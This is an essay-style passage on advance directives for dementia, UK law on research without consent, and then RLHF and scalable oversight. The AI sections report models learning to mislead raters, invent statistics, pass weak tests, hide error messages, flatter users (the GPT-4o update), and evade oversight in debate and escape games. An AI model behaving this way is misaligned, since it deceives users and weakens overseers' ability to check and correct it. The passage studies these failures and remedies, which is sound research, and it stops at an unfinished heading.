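As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no apparent order. According to Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known, though he had not expected anyone to enjoy such a life. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin later asked readers to imagine that, before her illness, Margo had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. If she now needs such treatment, should doctors let her die?

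Dworkin answered yes and gave two arguments, one of which concerns autonomy. He thought that we respect people's choices to protect their ability to shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. He rejected the explanation that we do so because people know best what is good for them, since we also let people smoke. In his view, Margo has lost the ability to shape her life in this way, so respecting her autonomy means following the last choice she made while she had it.

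His other argument concerns her welfare. Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as the pleasure of painting, from critical interests, which are what makes a person's life go better as a whole by their own standards. If a sailor wants his wooden boat to survive him, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake after he dies. Similarly, Margo may have wanted her life not to end in dementia. She can no longer think about this, but Dworkin held that it remains her interest and outweighs her enjoyment, so he concluded that letting her die would be best for her, too.

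In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (Jaworska, 1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska challenges a premise in each argument. She disputes that people with dementia can no longer have critical interests, and questions whether they have lost the capacity for autonomy. She argues that many of them can still value things. When people value something rather than merely want it, they think they are right to value it, their self-respect depends on it, and it matters to them beyond any pleasure it brings.

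A man in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still believe he should help others and feel ashamed when he doesn't, yet forget within minutes whom he meant to help. For Dworkin, autonomy includes being able to act on one's values, which this man mostly can't do. Jaworska thinks having the values matters most, and that other people can help him act on them. On her view, his present values should guide his care even if they conflict with what he wrote ten years ago.

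Carter suggests that a defender of Dworkin could compare dementia to a powerful hallucinogenic drug, which also alters the mind. If someone expressed strange new values under the drug, we wouldn't consider them that person's real values. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a drug wears off and the person would then have to live with what we had done. Margo won't recover, so only Margo as she is now, the one who paints, can live with the decision. Carter thinks surrogates should look for the patient's authentic preferences, partly in their current settled dispositions. If a painless treatment would save Margo's life, Carter would overrule the directive.

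The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser also objected to Dworkin, arguing that a decision made today can affect only the patient's present and future, so it should serve her present and future interests. Dworkin could answer with the example of the sailor's boat. Dresser also raised the possibility that severe dementia changes someone's psychology so much that a different person now exists. If that were true, Margo's directive would be one person's instruction to let another die. The earlier Margo would also have already ceased to exist, which few families would accept.

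Jaworska's argument is more convincing because it depends on something people can observe. Margo's carers could notice whether she is proud of her pictures or upset when somebody throws one away. Her happiness alone doesn't show whether she values anything in Jaworska's sense. If she merely enjoys painting, Dworkin's position is harder to dismiss.

Even then, the strength of the two interests should count. Jaworska argues in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that if the earlier Margo had only a mild preference to die, her present interest in living should prevail. More controversially, she argues that it should also prevail over some quite serious earlier wishes, because a period of dementia at the end can do only limited damage to a life that otherwise went well. That seems right for a contented patient who needs a simple, painless treatment, but much less clearly so for a frightened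 patient who would need months in hospital.

If developers trained a personalised predictor on what Margo wrote before her illness, it would predict what she wanted then, and so would favour her earlier wishes in this dispute without anyone noticing. As it became more accurate, it would recommend following the directive with more confidence. Earp and colleagues say that surrogates should also ask what patients want now, as far as they can express it. But a relative who receives a confident prediction may not realise that it leaves out Margo as she is now.

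Philosophers usually discuss directives that refuse treatment, but the recent survey of nearly 6,000 people suggests that patients with dementia may also be denied treatment they asked for. Respondents supported life-sustaining treatment in 39.8% of cases when the imaginary patient had normal cognition, but in only 21.5% when the patient had dementia. Even when the patient had left a directive asking for treatment, dementia made respondents 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it. According to Psychiatric News, the researchers suggest that some may have wanted to spare the patient pain, or may have wrongly assumed that nobody can live well with dementia. The short descriptions gave neither the severity of the dementia nor the chance of survival, so respondents may have imagined the worst. But they may also have underestimated life with dementia, as Firlik did until he met Margo.

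### An objection that stops research

A surrogate who decides about Margo's treatment has to give priority to either her earlier wishes or her present ones. Under the law on research in England and Wales, this choice is mostly unnecessary, because either an earlier or a present objection can keep a person out of a study.

Sections 30 to 34 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* cover research on people who can't consent to it, apart from clinical trials of medicines, which have their own rules. An approved body, normally a research ethics committee, must first accept the project. Under section 31, the study must concern a condition that affects the person, and researchers must have reason to think it would be less effective if it included only people who can consent. If the study won't benefit the person, it must pose negligible risk to them and must not significantly restrict their freedom or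 privacy.

Section 32 then requires researchers to consult someone who cares for the patient or takes an interest in their welfare, but isn't paid to do so. If they can't find anyone, they must nominate somebody unconnected with the project. The person consulted advises on whether the patient should take part and how the patient would probably have felt about it. This is a limited form of substituted judgement. Advice that the patient would have refused keeps them out of the study, while favourable advice only allows the researchers to go ahead.

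Under section 33 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, researchers may do nothing to a person "to which he appears to object (whether by showing signs of resistance or otherwise)", unless it is intended to protect the person from harm or to reduce or prevent pain or discomfort. Researchers must also respect any earlier refusal they know about. The person's interests "must be assumed to outweigh those of science and society", and the person can ask to leave "in any way" (Mental Health Law Online, *MCA s33 text*). Section 34 allowed special rules for people who had joined older studies while they had capacity and then lost it.

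An objection counts even if it is uninformed or unreasonable. A woman who pulls her arm away from a researcher may have mistaken him for someone else, but he still has to stop. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) describe this as a duty to respect any signs of resistance. This duty gives people with dementia a legal right to the same treatment that researchers should give animals under Mancini's contingent consent. The exception for harm resembles the rule suggested earlier for the cats in Cat Royale.

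The law can let either an earlier refusal or a present objection keep someone out of a study because people usually lose little by not taking part. The same rule would be dangerous for medical treatment, since people sometimes die without treatment. Even in research, the rule has a drawback. A man who once wrote that he wanted nothing to do with experiments can't join a study of music sessions, however much he seems to enjoy them now.

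### A companion robot in a care home

Devices for people with dementia show where this protection works and where it doesn't. Suppose researchers want to try a talking companion robot with a care-home resident, Ruth, who can't weigh what it would mean to have her conversations recorded. A committee approves the study, and Ruth's daughter says her mother always liked gadgets and would have agreed. On the second day, Ruth puts a towel over the robot.

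The researchers should treat the towel as an objection and take the robot away. The exception should not apply just because the robot reduces loneliness and loneliness is a kind of discomfort. By that reasoning, almost any product that its makers considered pleasant would qualify, and the right to object would mean very little. Ruth may have covered the robot only because its lights were too bright, so the researchers could dim them and offer the robot again another day, but they should stop if she covers it again.

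The researchers also need to find out whether residents like the robot. Asking the staff is easier, but they have a reason to think well of a robot that saves them work by keeping Ruth occupied. Ruth's daughter may be pleased that her mother has company when she can't visit. The staff and the daughter may also underestimate how well Ruth can answer. Although Ruth can't consent to the recording, she may well be able to say whether she wants the robot in the room.

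A fair study would ask residents simple questions while the robot was in front of them, and repeat the questions on several days. Because some people with dementia may say yes to please the person asking, the researchers could ask "Shall I leave it here?" on some days and "Shall I take it away?" on others. A resident who says yes to both hasn't expressed a preference. Staff would rate the resident's enjoyment without hearing those answers. If a resident consistently asked to have the robot removed while staff reported that she loved it, her answer should count for more, because the question is about her own experience. For residents who can't answer consistently, the researchers could put one comfortable chair near the robot and another well away from it, and see which one they choose.

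Monitoring devices are harder to refuse. If Ruth keeps pulling off a wristband that detects falls, the researchers can reasonably say that it is meant to protect her from harm, so her objection may not legally stop them. They should at least have to show that it prevents injuries and that a mat beside the bed wouldn't do the same job. A ceiling sensor would leave her with even less protection, because she can't object to something she hasn't noticed. Her daughter and the ethics committee would have to consider the loss of privacy on her behalf and should set a date for taking the sensor down.

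## AI trained on the approval of people who cannot check it

Ruth can judge whether she wants the robot in her room, because that depends only on how she feels about it. Rating an AI model's answer to a medical question is harder, because the answer can sound good and still be wrong. Developers nevertheless train AI models on such ratings, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters tend to make a certain mistake, the model can learn to give answers that exploit it.

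### How ratings become a reward

In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking non-experts which of two short clips looked better. With a language model, the method has three steps:

1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict the raters' choices.
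3. The developer trains the AI model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

The usual formula for predicting the choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which applies the logistic function to the difference between the two rewards:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is 73%.

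Suppose raters who can't check the facts prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a plain correct one 60% of the time. A reward model is trained to predict raters' choices, so it fits this preference accurately by giving the wrong answer a reward that is higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.

Training can turn this small advantage into a large one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The number β represents how hard the developer pushes for reward. If the model initially gives the wrong answer 20% of the time and the correct one 80%, the result is:

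| Training pressure (β) | Odds of the wrong answer | How often the model gives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.25 × 1.5⁵ = 1.9 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.25 × 1.5¹⁰ = 14.4 | 94% |

The raters only slightly favoured the wrong answer, but the model ends up giving it almost every time.

### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people. In one task, a small language model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words) by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming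 language had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked. They could write and run their own tests.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, first with a reward model built for the task and then separately with one built from the public's general preferences between chatbots. For each task, the raters judged answers to 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them. They earned more for correct judgements.

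| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All judgements that were mistaken, before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All judgements that were mistaken, after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

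The models' accuracy barely improved, but approval rose, much as sugar lowered newborns' pain scores without reducing their brain response. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more often than chance. They had not put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes for both versions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model learned to get past the raters' tests. Raters in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate them. One of its faulty programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem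 passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models that they rewarded only for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

### A judge that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the question-answering half of the experiment. The code cut each story to about a tenth of the average story length before showing it to the model. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text was too short to settle the question. The reward models saw none of the story, so they could reward arguments only for how correct they sounded.

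Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall.

The original team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that many companies have to shorten long texts to save computing power, and that the team had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check a long article. The second point is reasonable, but the paper had presented its method as standard RLHF without mentioning the missing story. The question-answering result therefore shows what can happen when the judge cannot see the evidence, but we can infer little from it about how often RLHF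 goes wrong in practice.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining errors would fool people. They also did not retrain the programming model. The original experiment's code had cut off about a third of the programming problems too, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the programming effect. The programming result is now the better evidence from that experiment.

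*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the main objection because its model had the relevant facts. The study tested a shopping assistant that could see a table of product features hidden from the shopper. A larger AI model played the shoppers, and RLHF trained the assistant to satisfy them at the end of the conversation. When the table showed that a product lacked the feature the shopper wanted, the assistant claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before this training and 67.9% afterwards. When the table left the feature blank, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

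The assistant did not seem to have become confused about the products. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that its claims no longer reliably matched those beliefs.

Rewarding a model outright for persuasion has a more extreme effect than ordinary RLHF, because RLHF raters often reject claims they can see are false. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models earned reward only for shifting a listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, one model went from about one invented claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

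### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Raters may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when the facts contradict them. Shapira and colleagues tested whether published reward models encourage sycophancy, using prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

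Shapira and colleagues then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers produced more sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less on the others.

One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. If the wrong answer in the earlier example agreed with the user, a penalty of 0.41 would exactly cancel its advantage. But applying the penalty requires knowing which beliefs are false, and raters who knew that might not have preferred the wrong answer. So the penalty is most useful where the developer already has the correct answers.

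In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not report how much the ratings contributed on their own.

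Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured approval too. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on those clicks will do well in a trial that counts clicks. The testers' unease came from a different source, so OpenAI should have given it more weight despite its vagueness.

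OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try new versions early. The new tests and the power to block a launch might help prevent sycophancy, though volunteers who like flattery would not help much.

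Even Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the evidence about paid raters, accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that users might be worse judges than paid raters because a rater who shares a mistake in a prompt will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it, and the person who wrote the prompt is especially likely to share it. A developer could test this by having a second group of people rate the same conversations and comparing the two sets of ratings.

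### Skill, time and a clear view

Raters may misjudge an answer because they lack the skill or time to check it, or because they cannot see what the AI system did.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied students who lacked the skill to check an AI's answers. The students answered two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and got 49% right, about what guessing would achieve. Each student later discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. On the last question, one the student had been unsure about, the model persuaded the student in 82% of cases when it argued for the wrong answer and 76% when it argued for the right one. The difference was not statistically significant, but the model was no more persuasive when it argued for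 the right answer.

The people who read passages in Wen's study mainly lacked time. They had three minutes, which was too short to check a well-written argument against thousands of words. The questions were within people's ability, since the official answers came from groups of three to five people who read the same kind of passage without a time limit.

Even a skilled rater with plenty of time can misjudge a system that hides part of its work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a rater values success at 1 and failure at 0, and believes that a log without errors means success 80% of the time. A failed installation then earns 0 if the error is visible and 0.8 if it is hidden, so training favours hiding it.

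Lang and colleagues prove a more general result for raters who judge sensibly from what they can see. If RLHF settles on behaviour that isn't the best, the system is making its work look better than it is, wasting effort on making a good impression, or both. They also show that a developer who knows what the rater can see, and what the rater assumes about the rest, can sometimes correct for this. In other cases, the ratings fit several goals equally well, and more ratings of the same kind won't show which is right.

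OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes this problem in one of the earliest RLHF systems. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

These failures need different remedies. An expert can make up for a rater's lack of skill, and a longer deadline or a smaller piece of work can make up for a lack of time. None of these would reveal an error that the system has deleted from the log, so the rater also needs the full record.

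Flattery doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. A user may know that a poem is mediocre and still click thumbs-up when the model praises it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a change in the rater's state can also bias ratings, whether or not the answer agrees with anyone. Better information may not change what these raters prefer, so developers also need evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

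### When approval is still a good guide

Training on human approval works well when a result is easier to check than to produce. Almost anyone can recognise a good backflip, even though writing a formula for one is difficult. DeepMind (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements.

Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind the 2017 method, argues in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that many things are easier to judge than to do. Sports fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and customers can choose a phone they couldn't build. He admits some exceptions, such as signatures, where writing your own is easier than telling whether a given scribble is yours. He also expects RLHF to start failing once AI takes on tasks too hard for people to evaluate reliably. Methods such as debate between AI models, AI critics and machine-checked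 proofs are attempts to delay that failure.

Below that point, raters don't have to be very good. If they prefer the *correct* answer 60% of the time in the earlier example, training with β at 5 reduces wrong answers from 20% to about 3%. Raters who choose at random give neither answer an advantage. The danger comes from errors in the same direction, so a developer should find out which way raters err as well as how often.

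A modest number of expert ratings can reverse ordinary raters' preference for a wrong answer. If ordinary raters prefer the wrong answer 60% of the time and experts only 5%, experts need to supply just over 18% of the comparisons for the correct answer to get the higher reward. This assumes that experts judge the same kinds of answers as everyone else. If they rate only answers that are easy to judge, the reward model may learn nothing useful about the hard ones.

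Later outcomes can correct approval even without experts. For Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, the trouble with ordinary RLHF is that raters have to predict how an answer will turn out, and the answer itself can influence the prediction. They trained one shopping assistant on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulation had shown whether the purchase met the shopper's needs. An AI model again played the raters during training, but 200 real people then tried the finished assistants:

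| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants did about equally well when judged only by how people felt right after the conversation. The simulation helped because it took the product's features from the table, regardless of what the assistant had said about them, so the assistant gained nothing by exaggerating.

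Seeing whether a model's answers were correct also helps people decide when to trust it. Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to follow a reliable adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, people followed the reliable adviser 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. But in the first experiment, even after students had just seen the model get four out of four questions wrong, it still persuaded 61% of them on a fifth question they were unsure about.

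People often never find out whether an AI model answered their question well, whereas a shopper soon learns whether a television has the right resolution. If a chatbot persuades someone to leave a job, they will never see how staying would have turned out, and they may go on rating the advice highly for years.

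## Helping people supervise AI that knows more than they do

People would give better ratings if something helped them check an answer before they approved it. *Scalable oversight* covers methods meant to let people supervise AI whose work they can't judge unaided. Most use other AI models as helpers. But people who can't tell a good answer from a bad one can't easily tell whether the help is working either.

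### Keeping the experts out until the end

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to test whether people can supervise AI that knows more than they do. An experimenter picks a task that an AI model can do better than ordinary people but worse than experts, so the model's ability is sandwiched between theirs. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting the experts or reading anything they have written. Once the ordinary people believe they have succeeded, the experts mark the results.

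*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor could read, along with outdated studies and ill-informed social media posts. People with no medical training would try to make it give only sound advice, and doctors would then judge the results.

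Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwich test, using two tasks that were easier to mark. Five people answered exam questions, many on specialised subjects. Another five answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Every question had four options, and participants could chat freely with an AI model. In each group, one person working alone did better than the model. The researchers excluded those two from the results because the test needs supervisors who know less than the model.

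| Correct answers | Exam questions | Timed reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, answers combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The people working with the model scored about ten percentage points higher than it did, although they often couldn't tell directly whether it was right. Some asked it for a quotation from the story and then searched the text for those words. Others asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time to expose contradictions. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic.

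They also became overconfident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the combined answer had the highest possible confidence, and 19% of those answers were wrong.

Bowman and colleagues simplified Cotra's design. No experts took part, because answer keys already existed, and participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real supervisors wouldn't. This feedback may not have mattered much, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

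A sandwich test needs an expert who knows the answer and can mark the results, just as the message-passing tests of assisted spelling needed a tester who knew what the pupil had seen. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that scalable oversight normally lacks such an expert, because people by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks that require it. It also asks what an overseer should do when an AI system trained under such oversight appears to misbehave, since the system may be wrong or may be right for reasons the overseer can't follow.

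Suitable tasks are also becoming scarce. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked for hard tests with reliable answers, but found that models had already mastered most of the candidates or that the answer keys contained too many mistakes. Many later experiments therefore use a task with known answers and make the supervisor weaker, often with a smaller AI model as the judge.

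### Two models argue in front of a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable AI systems should argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model decides who is right. A judge who couldn't find the flaw in a long argument might recognise it when the opposing system points it out. The researchers assume that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, training the systems to win debates should push them towards telling the truth.

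Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less consistent benefits on tasks where judges and debaters had the same information. Elasky and colleagues suggest that part of the gain in Khan's study came from debaters fetching evidence for the judge. That is useful, but it doesn't show that debate helps a judge who already has the evidence and can't understand it.

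In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people took part in experiments on scientific and technological developments that few of the public know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement. In the debate condition, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each making three short arguments, and chose again. About half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

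Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser stayed near half (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Guessing between two statements gives 50% accuracy on average, so the debate group started unusually low, and some of its gain could have come from people reconsidering bad guesses. Debate's final score was about nine points higher than the single adviser's, but the experiments averaged about 100 people each, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

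Among judges who read debates under similar conditions, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. But they made only 28% of the judgements, so a developer who relied on them alone would leave most questions unsettled.

Debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less so. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy was 13.1% before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. The instruction is artificial, since a model may just be playing the part it was given. Still, developers who hope to replace human judges with cheaper models can't assume the models will benefit from debate as people do.

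Debate's main weakness is that the judge may fall too far behind the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system that originated in chess. They took the ratings from a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The formula for a head-to-head contest is:

probability that the weaker side wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating gap ÷ 400))

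If two chatbots' ratings differ by 400 points, the weaker one would win 1 vote in 11. Engels and colleagues had models play four games in which one side tries to escape the other's oversight, and fitted curves to the results. They used the curves to estimate how well a trusted model could oversee one rated 400 points higher, through a chain of intermediate models where that helped.

In this estimate, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 10.0% in finding malicious behaviour hidden in code, and 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape from a company. These rates are not directly comparable, because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, while a random player almost never wins the other games. At 51.7%, the judge barely does better than chance, and the estimate approaches 50% as the gap in ability between the AI and its overseer widens.

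In those debates, a better judge improved the outcome, while a stronger debater was not noticeably harder to judge. That is encouraging if it also holds for models trained to win, but Engels and colleagues only tested models prompted to debate. They also warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Theorists also worry about obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater may make a persuasive argument too tangled for the judge to evaluate.

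### One critic instead of a debate

In a simpler arrangement, one model proposes an answer and a second model, the critic, gives reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with it. In earlier work that Elasky and colleagues review, such critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

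Elasky and colleagues tested critics on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, using a weaker model as the judge. They used hidden tests or solutions to check whether each proposed answer was correct. Across five pairings of stronger and weaker models, they compared judges that read only the proposer's defence with judges that also read the critic's response.

In three pairings, the critic clearly helped. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected hardly any more correct ones. This is useful for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for faulty reasoning, which is worse than failing to reward a correct answer. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided most of the benefit of a full debate with less work.

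In the other two pairings, the critic had no significant effect. Those critics were about as good as their judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they had little to add. The judges also checked the work less often once a critic had commented on it. They reported the critic's disagreement as one more opinion instead of testing the specific fault it described, such as an input that would make the program fail.

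Elasky and colleagues suggest that before relying on a critic, developers check whether it classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge verifies its claims. Both checks seem sensible, though five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The first check also requires answers already known to be right or wrong, so if a critic is meant for work that no expert can evaluate, developers would have to test it on easier material.

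The main weakness of critics appears in training, where rewarding them for persuading the judge can teach them to find fault with correct work. In preliminary runs for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), critics wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour length. The researchers stopped this by imposing a limit of up to 150 words, but such a limit would also prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle error at length.

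### Learning from a weaker teacher

All these methods leave a weak supervisor in charge, so it matters how much a strong model can learn from one. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this by training larger language models on imperfect labels from smaller ones, which is called weak-to-strong training. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as a kind of sandwich test, with the smaller model standing in for the people who lack expertise.

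The student can surpass its teacher because a large model has often picked up the relevant skill before this training begins, and the labels may only need to indicate which skill to use. If a small model mislabels 20% of film reviews more or less at random, its mistakes have no pattern for the student to copy, so the student can learn to tell positive reviews from negative ones more accurately than the small model does. But if the small model mislabels every sarcastic review, the student can learn that mistake too, just as it can when human raters err in one direction.

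Researchers summarise the outcome as the share of a performance gap that the training recovers:

gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is usually the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance when it learns from correct labels. If the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a strong model that scores 75% under weak supervision has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap.

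A 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues tested a similar method, in which the weak supervisor gives verdicts instead of labels. They trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems using verdicts from a smaller, less capable model. In the simple version, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the share of votes in favour became the reward. In the other version, the judge read a critique before voting. For example, if six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. They trained the same model in both roles. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run in which the model learned from them directly.

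| | Accuracy on problems kept out of training |
| --- | --- |
| The judge solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Model trained on the judge's verdicts alone (at its best) | 72.6% |
| Model trained on verdicts after a critique (at its best) | 74.7% |
| Model trained on correct answers (at its best) | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues report that adding the critic recovered 45% of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 = 45%

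The 45% is measured from the accuracy of the model trained without a critic, so it shows what the critic added. Measured from the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%, the model trained with a critic recovered about 76% of the gap and the model trained without one recovered 56%, so both outperformed the judge. A percentage of gap recovered is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the floor and the size of the gap. Here the 45% amounts to about two percentage points of accuracy.

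The results after the peak matter more. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its best for much longer. Developers who need a weak supervisor don't have the correct answers that would let them stop training at the peak. They would see only a rising reward, so a method that keeps accuracy steady is more useful to them than one with a slightly higher peak.

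Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues with less favourable results. Training with a critic also improved the solver's accuracy, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The two teams used different models, and Wells's problems were easy enough that the solver had little room to improve. Developers can't yet rely on a critic to keep a weak judge accurate unless they carefully adjust the rules.

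### Giving each question to whoever is likelier to be right

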